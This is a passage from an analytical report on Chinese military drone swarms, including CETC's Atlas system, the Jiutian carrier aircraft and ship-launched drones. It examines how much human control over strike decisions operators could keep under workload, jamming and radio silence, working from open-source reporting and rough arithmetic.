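Even the last version would reveal little about the PLA's rules for war, because the crew had placed the targets on a test range. If the software had chosen the wrong one, CETC would only have lost a different target and been somewhat embarrassed. Nobody on the range had to decide whether to trust the software to distinguish a command vehicle from an ambulance or a bus, as an officer might have to in a war.

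### How many targets one person can check

CCTV compared the operator of 96 drones to a person flying a hundred kites on a single string. Gramegna (2026) extends the comparison in *China's Atlas System*, with the operator setting the intent and direction and the kites working out the rest. Some arithmetic shows why an operator might have to work this way, and when they wouldn't need to.

If each drone finds its own target, an operator may want to check every one. Each check means looking at the picture, comparing it with the orders, and approving or refusing the strike. If a check takes 15 seconds, one operator would need 24 minutes to check 96 targets. If all 96 drones reached their targets within five minutes, the operator would have time to check only 20, and the other 76 drones would reach targets that nobody had examined. Checking every target in time would take five operators.

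The checks would take 50 minutes for the 200 drones claimed in January. Finishing them in five minutes would allow 1.5 seconds per drone.

Checking takes less time if the drones share targets. If twelve drones attack each of eight radars, to make sure that some get through, the operator needs only two minutes to check the eight targets. The March demonstration had one target, so a proper check would have delayed the strike by only 15 seconds. The time needed for checks therefore depends less on the number of drones per operator, which both broadcasts emphasized, than on the number of separate targets the swarm finds in a short time.

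An operator can check runways, fuel tanks and other fixed targets before launch. Drones that can stay up for an hour could also circle for 24 minutes while the operator checked each target. But circling would give up surprise and expose the drones to gunfire, and mobile targets might drive away. The pressure to delegate these checks is therefore strongest when a commander wants to hit many moving targets at once.

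In such an attack, one person can approve the search area, the type of target and the start time. If the link holds, they can also call off the attack or look closely at a few doubtful cases. But they cannot confirm what each of 96 drones is about to hit, or fly the drones if the software fails.

An operator who approves a type of target depends heavily on the software to recognize it. If the software were right 95 per cent of the time, an invented and perhaps generous figure, it would be wrong about five times in 96. An operator who had three seconds for each picture would probably miss most of those errors.

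The PLA could avoid much of this by using more people. Four extra operators are a small expense next to two launchers and 96 drones, and neither broadcast shows that the PLA plans to use one operator per swarm in wartime. But CCTV presented the small number of operators as an achievement. An army that bought such a system to save on operators would have a strong incentive to approve only areas and target types and let the software choose individual targets.

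### What the swarm does when the operator's link fails

Operators can't call off an attack once they lose the link to the swarm, so what was approved beforehand matters more. Chinese researchers and engineers have made several claims about how their swarms behave when jammed, some of which come closer than others to describing an attack.

Xiang's claim covers flight paths and searches. The Foreign Policy Research Institute quotes CETC's engineers making a "zero signal" claim that covers a whole mission, though it doesn't explicitly include a strike. The institute doesn't report any test that supports the engineers' claim.

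The most explicit claim about killing comes from a simulation described in a May 2026 paper by a Northwestern Polytechnical University team in *Acta Aeronautica et Astronautica Sinica*, China's leading aeronautics journal. According to DroneXL (2026), the team says its swarm keeps hunting after an enemy has jammed its radios and blinded its cameras, with a kill rate of 100 per cent.

The team calls its method heterogeneous graph spatio-temporal reasoning. In computing, a graph is a set of points with lines between the related ones. "Heterogeneous" means the points are of different kinds, such as drones and targets, and "spatio-temporal" means the software follows them through space and time. The name suggests that a drone that can no longer see or hear the others uses what it knew before to estimate where they and the targets are.

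DroneXL rightly advises heavy scepticism about the 100 per cent score. In a simulation, researchers control the enemy's behaviour as well as the swarm's, so a perfect score may mean only that the simulated enemy was too easy to beat. It also doesn't show at what point the method would fail. The result shows that Chinese researchers are working openly on swarms that keep attacking under jamming, but not that the PLA has such a swarm or would allow it to attack while out of contact.

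None of these statements, as reported, specifies how long a human's approval stays valid after the link is lost. Approval to attack a fixed radar will probably still make sense half an hour later, but approval to attack any command vehicle in a valley becomes outdated much faster, because the military vehicles may leave and civilian ones may arrive. A designer could set a time limit, after which the drones lock their weapons and return or keep searching. Buyers concerned about human control would want to know whether Atlas has such a limit.

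### CETC's own assessment

The September 2026 article from CETC's Intelligent Technology Research Institute also rates Chinese swarms on the five capabilities it proposes. According to the Global Times summary, it reports both progress and a gap in each.

| Capability | What CETC claims | What CETC says is still lacking |
|---|---|---|
| Survivability | Swarms of similar drones recover by themselves from losses, broken communications and electromagnetic interference | Resilience of mixed air, ground and sea swarms where an enemy denies them signals |
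| Situational awareness | Several drones combine their sensor data to sort targets, see through camouflage and fix positions | Reliable detection of small targets against cluttered backgrounds |
| Planning and decision-making | Large fixed-wing swarms change formation, plan routes and reallocate tasks by themselves | New tactics, and adaptation to an opponent who reacts |
| Mission execution | Swarms deploy quickly and cover the whole sequence from reconnaissance to strike and damage assessment | Coordination between air, ground and sea drones, and joint operations with other services |
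| Learning and evolution | Software improves through trial and error and through contests against simulated or real opponents | Learning fully by itself during operations |

The gap in planning would probably matter most in a war. CETC says that its drones can reallocate tasks, as in the auction example, but that adapting to an opponent is still being explored. Nothing in the script of the March test suggests that the targets moved, hid or fired back, so Atlas could have performed perfectly and still been unable to adapt to an opponent.

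CETC is also less confident about jamming than its engineers' "zero signal" remark suggests. In the article, it claims that swarms of similar drones can recover from interference, yet it lists jamming resistance among the areas where the industry should prioritise breakthroughs. Under Bresnick's rule for reading Chinese defence journals, such a recommendation suggests that the capability is lacking. Most likely, the drones can cope with some jamming, but CETC does not expect this to be enough against a strong enemy.

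CCTV and CETC also gave conflicting accounts of mixed swarms. In March CCTV advertised the ability to combine reconnaissance, electronic warfare and attack drones, and drones of different sizes. Six months later CETC wrote that mixed swarms would "gradually become viable" after further breakthroughs in algorithms, coordination and networking. CETC may count drones with the same airframe but different payloads as one type, which would remove part of the contradiction. Otherwise, the March broadcast described some capabilities that CETC did not yet consider ready.

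Other Chinese companies are working on the same problem. A subsidiary of the state-owned China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation plans to show an upgraded version of its Hongshan software at the Zhuhai air show in December 2026. *Upgraded China-made autonomous mission management system to debut at Airshow China 2026* (Liang, 2026) reports that the new version can connect drones with uncrewed ground vehicles and boats, whereas the 2024 version focused on coordinated drone flights.

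CETC judges a swarm by whether it survives, sees, plans, acts and learns. Human control is not one of these five capabilities, and the Global Times summary does not cover how an operator approves or stops a strike. The omission is consistent with how an engineering institute sees its job, and the PLA may set those rules itself. Still, CETC's most candid public account of its swarms does not answer the question that the March broadcast left open.

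The admitted gaps deserve more trust than the claimed achievements, because a company that wants to sell swarms has little reason to invent weaknesses. SlashGear notes that all the public information about Atlas comes from Chinese state media and experts with ties to the state, and that nobody has independently verified it. CETC itself complains that the industry pays too much attention to hype, and it calls for more testing, including realistic drills. According to CCTV, Chinese researchers flew drone swarms through Typhoon Noul in July, which must have been a harder test of flying than a calm day on a range. But the researchers were there to measure the weather, and the flights did not test the swarms against jamming or enemy fire.

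## The Jiutian drone carrier aircraft

The truck-launched drones that CCTV showed in early 2026 probably have a range of somewhat over 100 kilometres. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, so they might not be able to cross it. A mothership, meaning a larger aircraft or vessel that releases smaller drones, could carry them most of the way. The best-known Chinese candidate is the Jiutian, a large uncrewed jet from the state-owned Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC).

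### From the air show to the first flight

AVIC first showed the Jiutian at the Zhuhai air show in November 2024. The aircraft first flew on 11 December 2025, making a short flight that began and ended at an airport in Pucheng, Shaanxi province. Zhao (2025) reported in China Daily's *Large, unmanned jet makes maiden flight* that, according to AVIC, engineers tested the overall design and basic flight performance. AVIC did not claim to have tested the drone bay. State television footage showed the aircraft flying with its wheels down, a common precaution on a first flight.

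Kadidal noted in the Janes report *China's Jiutian drone swarm-launching UAV conducts first flight* that the aircraft that flew had the same serial number, 004, as the one at Zhuhai. The Aviationist, a military aviation site, had suggested the Zhuhai aircraft could be a full-sized mock-up. The matching number makes this less likely, though it is easy to paint the same number on two aircraft.

AVIC says the Jiutian has a maximum take-off weight of 16 tonnes, a payload of up to 6 tonnes, a wingspan of 25 metres and a ceiling of 15,000 metres. It also claims an endurance of 12 hours and a ferry range of 7,000 kilometres. For comparison, the longer-range versions of the American MQ-9 Reaper weigh just under six tonnes at take-off, according to The War Zone's *China’s High-Flying Swarm Mothership Drone Has Flown* (2025).

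Outlets disagree on some details. The War Zone gives a top speed of 378 knots and Kadidal gives 385, both citing AVIC. VPK.name's *Несёт сотню дронов*, a Russian repost, mentions reports of a take-off weight of up to 20 tonnes. Zhao and Kadidal both name AVIC's First Aircraft Institute as the designer and Shaanxi Unmanned Equipment Technology as the customer, while Defense Magazine's *Jiutian SS-UAV* credits the design to another state company, the China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation. Zhao and Kadidal's version is safer to rely on because they worked from Chinese announcements.

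A fully loaded Jiutian would probably fly much less than its ferry range of 7,000 kilometres. Ferry range normally means the distance an aircraft can cover with full tanks and little or no payload. Carrying 6 tonnes of drones leaves only 10 tonnes of the Jiutian's maximum take-off weight for the airframe, engine and fuel.

### Real releases and animated ones

As of early December 2026, no public report appears to describe the Jiutian releasing a drone. In April 2026, Army Recognition's *China Advances Jiutian Drone Mothership for Battlefield Logistics and Swarm Deployment* reported that civil aviation officials had inspected the flight test centre at Weinan, but it still attributed the swarm releases to concepts from state media. The Vietnamese site Soha, in *Phát hiện láng giềng Việt Nam có loại máy bay*, describes the first flight as the start of testing before the aircraft enters service.

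The next obvious occasion for the Jiutian to appear is Airshow China in Zhuhai, which runs from 7 to 13 December, according to Global Times' *PLA Air Force trains for upcoming Airshow China in Zhuhai* (2026). The 2024 show took place in November, but this one had not yet opened in early December. Trevithick's *China’s Largest Publicly Disclosed Stealth Flying Wing Showcased At Zhuhai Airshow* (2026) focuses on a different aircraft, the CH-7 reconnaissance drone. Even if the Jiutian appears, a parked aircraft with an open bay would add little to what AVIC showed in 2024.

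In May 2025, seven months before the Jiutian's first flight, Chinese state television broadcast an animation of the aircraft in combat. According to The Aviationist, it shows a group of Jiutians releasing hundreds of quadcopters and winged drones, which coordinate to overwhelm American aircraft carriers and their escorts before anti-ship missiles follow. The same month, a Chinese diplomat wrote on social media that the aircraft itself would fly in June.

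An animation like this is evidence of little beyond what Chinese state television wanted viewers to imagine. The animators decided that the drones would find the ships, their radio links would hold and the defences would fail. They did not have to settle whether a person approved each target. The Aviationist argues that merely displaying such a system serves deterrence and propaganda, and it found little sign that the PLA was interested in buying the Jiutian.

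By December the official emphasis had shifted to civilian uses. The Chinese military's account on X promoted the Jiutian for cargo delivery, disaster relief and mapping, a focus The Aviationist found unusual. AVIC may simply want both military and civilian customers.

A much smaller Chinese carrier drone, made by the company Zhongtian Feilong, has dropped another drone in flight, which the Jiutian has not done. The company released a video of the drop on 1 April 2021, filmed during a "technical verification" flight on 20 March. Murray and Dominguez, in *Chinese company Zhongtian Feilong unveils UAV 'mothership'*, describe a twin-boom aircraft with four rotors for vertical take-off, a rear propeller for forward flight and a dispenser under its belly. The video appears to show four small drones.

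The company called this an "unmanned airborne swarm system" and suggested that one flight could release a loitering munition, a jamming drone and a reconnaissance drone together. The film is good evidence that the dispenser worked, but the four drones did not necessarily share any information after release. Releasing a hundred drones from a jet would also be harder, because each has to clear the fuselage, unfold its wings and avoid the others in fast, disturbed air.

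### How many drones fit in six tonnes

Zhao reports that the Jiutian's bay can hold "over 100" loitering munitions or small attack drones. Other outlets write of "hundreds", including Dir.bg in its Bulgarian report *Гигантският дрон-майка на Китай направи първия си полет (видео)*, which also describes AVIC's own concept as releasing dozens.

The payload limit allows a rough check. The dispenser's weight also counts toward that limit, and the last column shows the result if the dispenser takes up a quarter of the payload, a share chosen only for illustration.

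| Drones on board | Weight available for each, without a dispenser | Weight available for each, with a 1,500 kg dispenser |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 kg | 45 kg |
| 200 | 30 kg | 22.5 kg |
| 300 | 20 kg | 15 kg |

Existing loitering munitions suggest what drones of these weights can do. Israel's Hero-400 weighs about 40 kilograms, carries a warhead of about 10 kilograms and has a range of about 150 kilometres. The American Switchblade 600 weighs about 15 kilograms without its launch tube, carries an anti-tank warhead and has a range of about 40 kilometres.

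A load of "over 100" drones is therefore plausible by weight, and such drones could damage radars, parked aircraft and the exposed equipment on a warship's deck. A single aircraft could carry "hundreds" only if the drones had much shorter range. Several Jiutians, as in the animation, could reach that number more easily. Bulky drones may also fill the bay before the aircraft reaches its weight limit.

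The number falls quickly with larger drones. Iran's Shahed-136, which can fly more than 1,000 kilometres, weighs around 200 kilograms, so six tonnes would allow for 30 of them only if the dispenser weighed nothing. China Times' *共軍「空中航母」神秘任務箱戰力驚人*, a Taiwanese report from the 2024 show, says the bay could hold a hundred cruise missiles or small drones. A hundred cruise missiles is not credible, since each could weigh only 60 kilograms, a small fraction of the weight of an ordinary cruise missile.

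In the same report, Zhang Yanting, a former deputy commander of Taiwan's air force, says that the Jiutian's weapon stations can hold small drones and that it could drop 10 or 20 attack drones at once. He also describes land-attack and anti-ship missiles under the wings, but these would count against the same six tonnes. If the aircraft carried two tonnes of missiles and the same 1,500-kilogram dispenser, a hundred drones could weigh at most 25 kilograms each.

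At Zhuhai, the English label on the bay read "Isomerism Hive Module", which puzzled foreign observers because isomerism is a term from chemistry. The Chinese word 异构 can mean "isomeric" in chemistry and "heterogeneous" in computing, so AVIC probably meant a hive for mixed types of drone. AVIC later confirmed that the label referred to launching swarms, according to The War Zone. In September 2026, CETC still described mixed swarms as needing breakthroughs.

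### Whether it could get close enough

The Jiutian's 25-metre straight wing and top speed of about 700 kilometres an hour make it an easy target for modern air defences, so the usual argument is that it would stay away from them. Wang Yanan, the editor of *Aerospace Knowledge* magazine, told Zhao that Jiutians could patrol beyond an enemy's air defences. El Español's *Así es 'Jiutian', la nave nodriza autónoma de China* (2026) likewise describes the carrier staying at a safe distance while its drones enter defended areas. Warrior Maven's *China's New Aerial Mothership Drone Will Launch 100 Drones* compares the idea to the "arsenal plane" that the Pentagon once discussed, which would have launched weapons and drones from long range.

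This works well for the long-range anti-ship cruise missiles in Wang's example, but less well for a hundred light drones. According to the US Navy, its SM-2 air-defence missile has a range of up to about 165 kilometres, which is farther than the Hero-400 can fly, and an American carrier's fighters can reach much farther.

An aircraft carrier can also sail away from the drones at over 30 knots, or about 56 kilometres an hour. The drones of CETC's Swarm-2 launcher reach 100 kilometres an hour and fly for more than an hour, according to Al Bayan. If the Jiutian released similar drones at a carrier sailing directly away, they would gain only about 44 kilometres on it in an hour, so the Jiutian would have to release them well inside the range of the ship's missiles.

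Altitude is another possible answer. VPK.name writes that the 15,000-metre ceiling puts the aircraft out of reach of many air-defence systems. That is true of short-range ones, but long-range missiles such as the SM-2 can climb higher. Altitude does extend the drones' range, because a drone that glides 10 kilometres for every kilometre it descends could cover 150 kilometres before it needed its motor. The price is that everyone can see the carrier. The distance at which a radar can see an aircraft over the curve of the Earth is roughly

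d ≈ 4.1 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

where d is in kilometres and the two heights are in metres. A ship's radar 20 metres above the water could in principle see a Jiutian at 15,000 metres from about 520 kilometres away. At 100 metres the Jiutian would stay hidden until it was about 60 kilometres away, but its drones would have no height to glide from.

The Jiutian has no crew, so losing one is easier to accept, but a single missile could still destroy a hundred drones before release. The aircraft makes more sense against weakly defended islands, or after other weapons have broken up the air defences. It could also carry a few dozen heavier drones with longer range instead of the widely reported "over 100".

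### Mothership warfare and the carrier's computer

Chinese military writers had a name for such operations before the Jiutian appeared. A 2019 article in *China Military Science* discussed "mothership warfare" (舰群战, literally "ship-group warfare") and argued for putting computing on the carrier. The carrier can also be a ship, as the Chinese name suggests.

There are good engineering reasons to do the heavy computing on the carrier. A 45-kilogram drone has to divide its weight between the warhead, fuel or batteries, and electronics, whereas a jet can power and cool a much larger computer. The carrier is also meant to return, so its computer can be used again, while an expensive processor in an attack drone would be destroyed when the drone hit its target. And a computer that receives pictures from many drones can compare views of the same object from different sides, which should help it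 tell a command vehicle from a lorry.

The disadvantage is that the drones would depend on the carrier. Coordination would be hierarchical, with the Jiutian at the top, so an enemy who shot it down or jammed its radio would cut the drones off from their best computer when they most needed it. The article was published five years before AVIC unveiled the Jiutian, but that does not prove that anyone designed the aircraft around the idea.

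### Who could decide what

A ground crew, the carrier's software or the released drones could make the decisions on a Jiutian mission, though each would probably make some of them.

Over long distances, the ground crew would need a satellite link. The War Zone reports a dome on the aircraft's nose that is consistent with one. A signal takes about a quarter of a second to travel through a satellite in high orbit, so the round trip from image to operator and back adds about half a second. This delay makes it harder to steer a drone into a moving vehicle but hardly matters for approving a target, so distance alone is no reason to take strike authorization away from people.

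Capacity is more of a problem. If each of a hundred drones sent video at two megabits a second, which is a modest assumption, the carrier would have to relay 200 megabits a second continuously. It could avoid most of this traffic by sending only still pictures of likely targets, but its software would then choose which pictures the operator saw. If the software found sixty vehicles and forwarded pictures of ten, the operator could approve every strike without knowing about the other fifty.

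The carrier's software might do far more than filter pictures. *China's 16-tonne 'drone mothership' makes first flight* (Gong, 2025) reports state media's claim that the Jiutian can "deploy and manage" a swarm. "Manage" could mean anything from relaying an operator's orders to assigning targets. Hongshan, mission-management software from a rival state company, has no publicly known link to the Jiutian, but it gives some idea of what Chinese engineers want from such a system. According to Liang, it takes account of the mission's objectives, the surroundings and models of what each vehicle can do.

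Jamming forces more decisions to be made aboard the drones, because radio signals weaken with the square of distance. If a drone is 150 kilometres from its carrier and 5 kilometres from an enemy jammer, and the two transmitters have equal power and similar antennas, the jammer's signal reaches the drone (150 ÷ 5)² = 900 times more strongly than the carrier's. Directional antennas and frequency hopping can make up some of the difference, but the carrier's signal will be hardest to receive as the drones reach the target. The drones will often still be able to communicate with one another, because they fly close together.

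Some Chinese authors conclude that systems at the edges of a network should be able to make their own decisions. According to Asia Times (2026), a 2025 article by Wang Chaochen and others in the journal *Air & Space Defense* contrasts the "kill chain", in which the loss of one link stops an attack, with a "kill web" that connects scattered sensors and weapons in many ways. The web would use edge computing, which processes data close to where sensors collect it, and "local autonomous decision-making". The phrase does not specify whether a drone that has lost contact may only choose a new route or may also choose a new target.

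19FortyFive, an American defence commentary site, is less cautious. It describes an emerging Chinese model in which a person orders a search for naval targets, and the swarm then chooses routes, allocates targets and decides the order of attacks. That is a reasonable account of group-level autonomy, but it would be rash to treat it as PLA policy on strikes. Li Jiafu's table, for example, did not leave strikes to "on the loop" machines.

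Losing the control link is harder to handle safely when drones are launched from the air. A truck-launched drone that loses contact early in its flight may have enough fuel to turn back, and its crew can recover it. A small drone released far out over the sea probably has nowhere to land. Murray and Dominguez thought the Feilong carrier probably could not recover its drones in the air, and AVIC has not shown the Jiutian doing so. Once such a drone has lost its operator and is nearly out of fuel, it can crash harmlessly or attack something. A commander who expects heavy jamming therefore has a reason to approve a whole category of target before release, because otherwise a hundred drones may be wasted.

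The longer a drone flies after release, the less a human's original choice of target determines what it hits. A drone flying 150 kilometres at 100 kilometres an hour takes an hour and a half, in which time a ship at 30 knots could move more than 80 kilometres. An operator could approve an attack on one ship before release, but the drones would have to find it again and recognize it. If a tanker or a ferry were also in the area, the safety of its crew would depend on how well the software recognized the target.

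## Launching swarms from ships

A ship can carry far more drones than an aircraft with a six-tonne payload, and it can wait near an enemy fleet for weeks. China has several ships built to carry drones, and a Chinese company has tested a large group of uncrewed boats. But no published account of these vessels describes a warship launching a group of drones that then worked together.

| When | Vessel | What took place | On whose word |
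|---|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | 56 small uncrewed boats | A group manoeuvred together, without a mother ship | The manufacturer |
| 2022 | A navy catamaran | Helicopter drones appeared in a short clip | State television |
| November 2023 | Research ship *Zhu Hai Yun* | The ship sailed around Taiwan | An American think tank, from tracking data |
| November 2025 | Amphibious ship *Sichuan* | The ship made its first sea trial | State media |
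| January 2026 | A navy unit in training | Several attack drones flew against maritime targets, from an unreported launch site | State television |
| October 2026 | *Sichuan* | One type of large drone took off and landed | A navy source, through state media |

### Fifty-six boats off the Wanshan islands

In late May 2018 Yunzhou, a company in Zhuhai also known as Oceanalpha, released a video of 56 miniature boats moving together near the Wanshan islands, south of Hong Kong. China Daily's *Drone boats perform as fleet amid Wanshan islands* (2018) gave the previous record as 40 American boats, but Yunzhou itself had used 81 that February, when boats with lights formed an arrow for a televised Spring Festival gala. Aerial drone shows have also used more vehicles than tests.

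The boats reportedly assembled quickly, kept formation, regrouped automatically and avoided obstacles. China Daily adds that they carried out "dynamically assigned tasks" under fault-tolerant control. If other boats took over the job when one failed, the swarm was assigning tasks autonomously as a group. But The Defense Post's *China releases video of 56-boat drone swarm near Hong Kong* (2018) describes the boats avoiding obstacles and forming shapes, ending with the outline of an aircraft carrier, which a larger uncrewed boat passes through. The boats could have done all of this by following a script if the programmers knew where the obstacles were.

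Boats are in some ways easier to coordinate than fixed-wing drones because a boat can stop when something goes wrong, but boats cannot avoid a collision by passing over one another. The National Interest's *Chinese Robo-Boats Swarm the South China Sea* (2018) called the demonstration rudimentary and noted that the boats did not appear to carry weapons, although Yunzhou had shown an armed boat the year before.

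Yunzhou, a company whose other products sample water and predict algae blooms, promoted its "shark-pack tactic" as a way to overwhelm enemies at sea (Zhao, 2018, *Unmanned vessels alter sea battles*). The company's claim is little evidence of what the navy wanted.

### A research ship with room for fifty vehicles

Yunzhou also helped design the *Zhu Hai Yun*, an 88-metre research ship that can navigate by itself. It entered service on 12 January 2023, according to Xinde Marine News' *China builds world's first autonomous seaborne drone-carrier* (2023). The ship is meant to carry more than 50 uncrewed aircraft, boats and underwater vehicles. *Skirting the Shores*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that together they could survey an area 160 kilometres across, from 4,000 metres above the surface to 1,500 metres below it.

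A laboratory owned by the Zhuhai city government and run by Sun Yat-sen University operates the ship. *Autonomous Drone Carrier*, an article on deeplearning.ai, wrongly calls it a naval ship. However, CSIS finds that the ship has close ties to the PLA. A defence contractor's institute built it in a yard that also builds warships, and in November 2023 the ship circled Taiwan on a route that went beyond an ordinary research voyage.

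CSIS describes the ship as a platform on which China could test networked swarms, but does not report that anyone has done so or that the ship launched any drones off Taiwan. Even a successful test of all 50 vehicles would reveal little about strikes, because survey vehicles can divide up the seabed without anyone authorizing an attack. Xie, in *China's world-first drone carrier is a new 'marine species' using AI*, relays a more aggressive publicity claim that the vessel can intercept, besiege and expel "invasive targets", though expelling an intruder could still mean surrounding it with unarmed boats.

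### One type of drone from the *Sichuan*

The *Sichuan* is a better guide to the navy's intentions. It is the first Type 076, a class of amphibious assault ship that carries troops, vehicles and landing craft, and it displaces more than 40,000 tonnes. Its electromagnetic catapult and arresting cables let it operate drones too heavy to take off from an ordinary deck.

The Sichuan's first voyage, from 14 to 16 November 2025, was a builder's trial, according to Naval News' *Chinese Type 076 Amphibious Assault Ship 'Sichuan' Starts Sea Trials In Shanghai* (2025). The official announcement said the voyage would mainly test the ship's power and other systems. A few days later, the Chinese military expert Zhang Junshe suggested that the ship could in future catapult stealth drones in rapid succession and that swarms might become its "ace capability", as CGTN's *PLA warship Sichuan* (2025) reported.

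A computer-generated film of several drones on the deck followed in July 2026. *China's first amphibious assault ship enters final trials* (Press Trust of India, in The Pioneer, 2026) describes a GJ-21 leaving the catapult while five more wait beside the ship's island. The GJ-21 is the naval version of the GJ-11, a stealthy jet drone. In August, state television showed a real catapult test with a dead load, a weight that stands in for an aircraft.

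The first reported flight came on 30 October. Xinhua's *China's first shipborne stealth reconnaissance-strike integrated drone completes first takeoff, landing* (2026) cites a navy source who said that the GJ-21 had recently taken off from and landed on the *Sichuan*. Xinhua does not mention a group launch, weapons or who controlled the aircraft. According to Global Times' *Successful takeoff & landing of China's GJ-21 shipborne stealth drone marks milestone* (2026), a Defence Ministry spokesperson called the flight an important milestone a week later but did not mention swarms.

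In China Military's *Type 076 amphibious assault ship becomes world's 1st catapult-capable drone carrier* (2026), the military affairs expert Song Zhongping says that the ship has achieved "basic combat capability" as a drone carrier, but a take-off and a landing are far short of combat. His claim of a "global first" also depends on the type of ship, since an American X-47B drone took off by catapult from an aircraft carrier and landed on one in 2013.

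A catapult is a slow way to assemble a large swarm. If the *Sichuan* launched a drone every two minutes, the six in the animation would take ten minutes to launch, whereas CETC's Swarm-2 truck can launch 48 small drones in under two and a half minutes. One operator could check the targets of six GJ-21s individually, so the ship's current aircraft create much less pressure to delegate targeting decisions than a truckload of small drones does.

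Launch tubes would let a ship launch more drones, and they need no flight deck. A crew could in principle put the tubes in shipping containers on a merchant vessel. It is unclear whether anyone in China has launched a group of drones this way, and a photograph of containers on a deck would not be enough to tell. Using merchant vessels like this would also endanger ordinary merchant ships, because an enemy would have reason to suspect any of them of carrying drones.

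### What is harder at sea

A returning drone has to match the ship's course and speed and catch a cable while the deck rises and falls. In Global Times' *Experts highlight role of automated assistance system in GJ-21 stealth drone's takeoff* (2026), the commentator Wei Dongxu says the drone probably senses the ship's movements "through signals" and adjusts by itself. Wang Yunfei, who also discussed Atlas, adds that a pilot can react at once to an updraft or downdraft, while a drone depends on its onboard AI and remote control. The autonomy they describe is for flying the drone, not for choosing targets.

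The ship will also have moved since launch. At 20 knots it covers about 110 kilometres in three hours, so a drone that flies back to its starting point won't find it there. Either the ship has to transmit its position to the drone, or the crew has to set a meeting place in advance and bring the ship to it. Small drones fired from launch tubes may have no way to land at all, like those released from a Jiutian far out at sea.

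Wind affects small drones most. A 50-kilometre-an-hour headwind halves the range and speed over the water of a drone that flies at 100 kilometres an hour. Salt corrodes connectors and motors, which matters for drones that may sit in their tubes for months. Waves clutter a sensor's view, and CETC lists poor detection of small targets against cluttered backgrounds as one weakness of Chinese swarms.

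Distance limits radio contact with the drones even without jamming. The radar horizon formula, which works about equally well for radio, gives an antenna 20 metres above the water a range of about 60 kilometres to a drone flying at 100 metres. At 3,000 metres the range rises to about 240 kilometres, but enemy radars can then detect the drone from much farther away. To stay low and keep in touch beyond the horizon, the drones need a satellite or a relay aircraft.

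### Why a silent ship has to decide in advance

A warship that transmits helps its enemies find it. Receivers in two places can each measure the direction of the signal, and the two lines cross at the ship. A captain who wants to hide may therefore order radio silence, with the following consequences for a drone attack:

1. The ship launches its drones and switches off its transmitters. It can still listen, because receiving a signal does not give away its position.

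2. An hour later the drones find a vessel and send back a picture, which the crew can see.

3. An officer looks at the picture and decides that the drones should attack. To tell them, the ship would have to transmit.

4. The ship stays silent, so the drones have only the permission they had at launch. If it covers this vessel, they can attack. If it does not, they can keep watching, leave or run out of fuel.

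If the ship is to stay silent after launch, the captain has to give the drones enough authority to strike beforehand or accept that they will not strike. An officer who sees from the incoming picture that the drones have mistaken a ferry for a warship cannot stop the attack without transmitting and exposing the ship.

The ship has to choose between radio silence and human approval of the strike only if nobody else can reach the drones. A headquarters on land could receive the picture by satellite and send the approval itself. The ship could also aim a narrow beam at a relay aircraft, or break silence for a fraction of a second, since an approval is a very short message. Each method keeps a person in charge of the strike, but an enemy may jam the satellite, shoot down the relay aircraft or detect the brief transmission.

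The captain knows about radio silence beforehand, unlike jamming. Engineers can treat jamming as a fault and program the drones to return when it happens. The same rule would send every drone home from a mission meant to be flown in silence, so the navy would need separate instructions for such missions. If the truck-launched drones shown in January 2026 really can continue without their operator, as Al Bayan reported, that ability would be especially useful at sea. Silence would also cut the drones off from the carrier's computer, on which Chinese ideas of mothership warfare rely.

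All this follows from how radio works, not from evidence of a PLA rule. Neither Xinhua nor the Global Times mentions radio silence in its coverage of the *Sichuan*.

Approval given before launch is harder to rely on when the target is a ship rather than a fixed radar. At 30 knots, a ship could be anywhere in a circle of about 9,700 square kilometres after one hour and 39,000 after two. If there were one civilian vessel for every 100 square kilometres, a figure chosen only for illustration, the drones would have to tell the target apart from about 97 other vessels after one hour and nearly 390 after two.

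Most large merchant ships broadcast their identity and position, which would help the drones exclude them. But a warship can broadcast a false identity, and a frightened merchant crew may switch off its transmitter. An order to attack any aircraft carrier is much safer than an order to attack any naval supply ship, because few other vessels look like carriers, while many tankers look like supply ships.

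### The navy's practice enemy

The most recent account of the navy using multiple attack drones comes from an exercise in defending against them. Morris and colleagues recount that on 4 January 2026 state television showed a unit starting its annual training cycle. A "blue force", which plays the enemy in PLA exercises, flew several attack drones at very low altitude against maritime targets. The defending "red force" responded with shipborne missiles and other interception systems. According to the broadcast, the unit recreated an attack by several waves of suicide drones to test its equipment.

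Ships have less warning of drones that fly low. A radar 20 metres above the water can detect a drone flying at 10 metres from only about 30 kilometres away. At 180 kilometres an hour, the drone covers that distance in ten minutes. If 60 arrive together, the defenders have an average of ten seconds for each. This pressures the defenders to automate their weapons, but software that fires at an incoming drone does not have to determine whether there are people aboard.

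The exercise shows that the navy takes such attacks seriously and has crews who can fly them. Those crews learn which approaches get past a Chinese warship's defences, and some of that knowledge would help them attack a foreign one. But an opposition force is meant to imitate an enemy, so its tactics are better evidence of what the PLA expects to face than of what it plans to do. The account does not show whether the drones coordinated, since several waves can follow preset paths without doing so. The organizers had chosen the targets, and the drones did not have to pick them out from civilian traffic.

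The navy has also bought ships for this work. One, a catamaran launched in May 2021, seems intended to imitate drone swarms, missile salvoes and electronic attacks, according to The War Zone's *China's Naval Mothership For Aerial Drones Looks To Be Operational*. Asia Times reported that a state television clip showed five landing spots and two types of helicopter drone. The same shipyard later built a larger vessel that John Michael Dahm, a former US Navy intelligence officer, identified as a small drone carrier. He told Breaking Defense that the ship would let the blue force launch and recover fixed-wing drones, but that its true purpose would probably stay unknown until it was in service.

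The War Zone's *Chinese 'Mini Drone Carrier' Seen Being Used As Test Ship* suggests the yard's vessels are largely for training and testing but could have a role in real operations. Their five landing spots would support only a small group of helicopter drones at a time. A larger deck and crews with experience of flying drones at warships would be more useful in a war, if the navy chose to arm the drones.

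## PLA theory of intelligentized warfare and the uses of swarms

The Chinese navy practises defending against waves of attack drones, and PLA theorists have long written about using such waves against other countries. The Taiwanese officers 陳 and 徐 trace the idea to a US military concept of swarm operations from the late 1990s. Chinese engineers were publishing technical papers on drone swarms by 2003, 13 years before CETC showed its 67 drones at Zhuhai.

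Strategists took longer to fit swarms into a theory of war. The 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, from the Academy of Military Science, still dealt mainly with informatized war. The 2019 defence white paper described intelligent warfare as "on the horizon". The National Defence University's 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy* treated military competition in AI as a separate subject.

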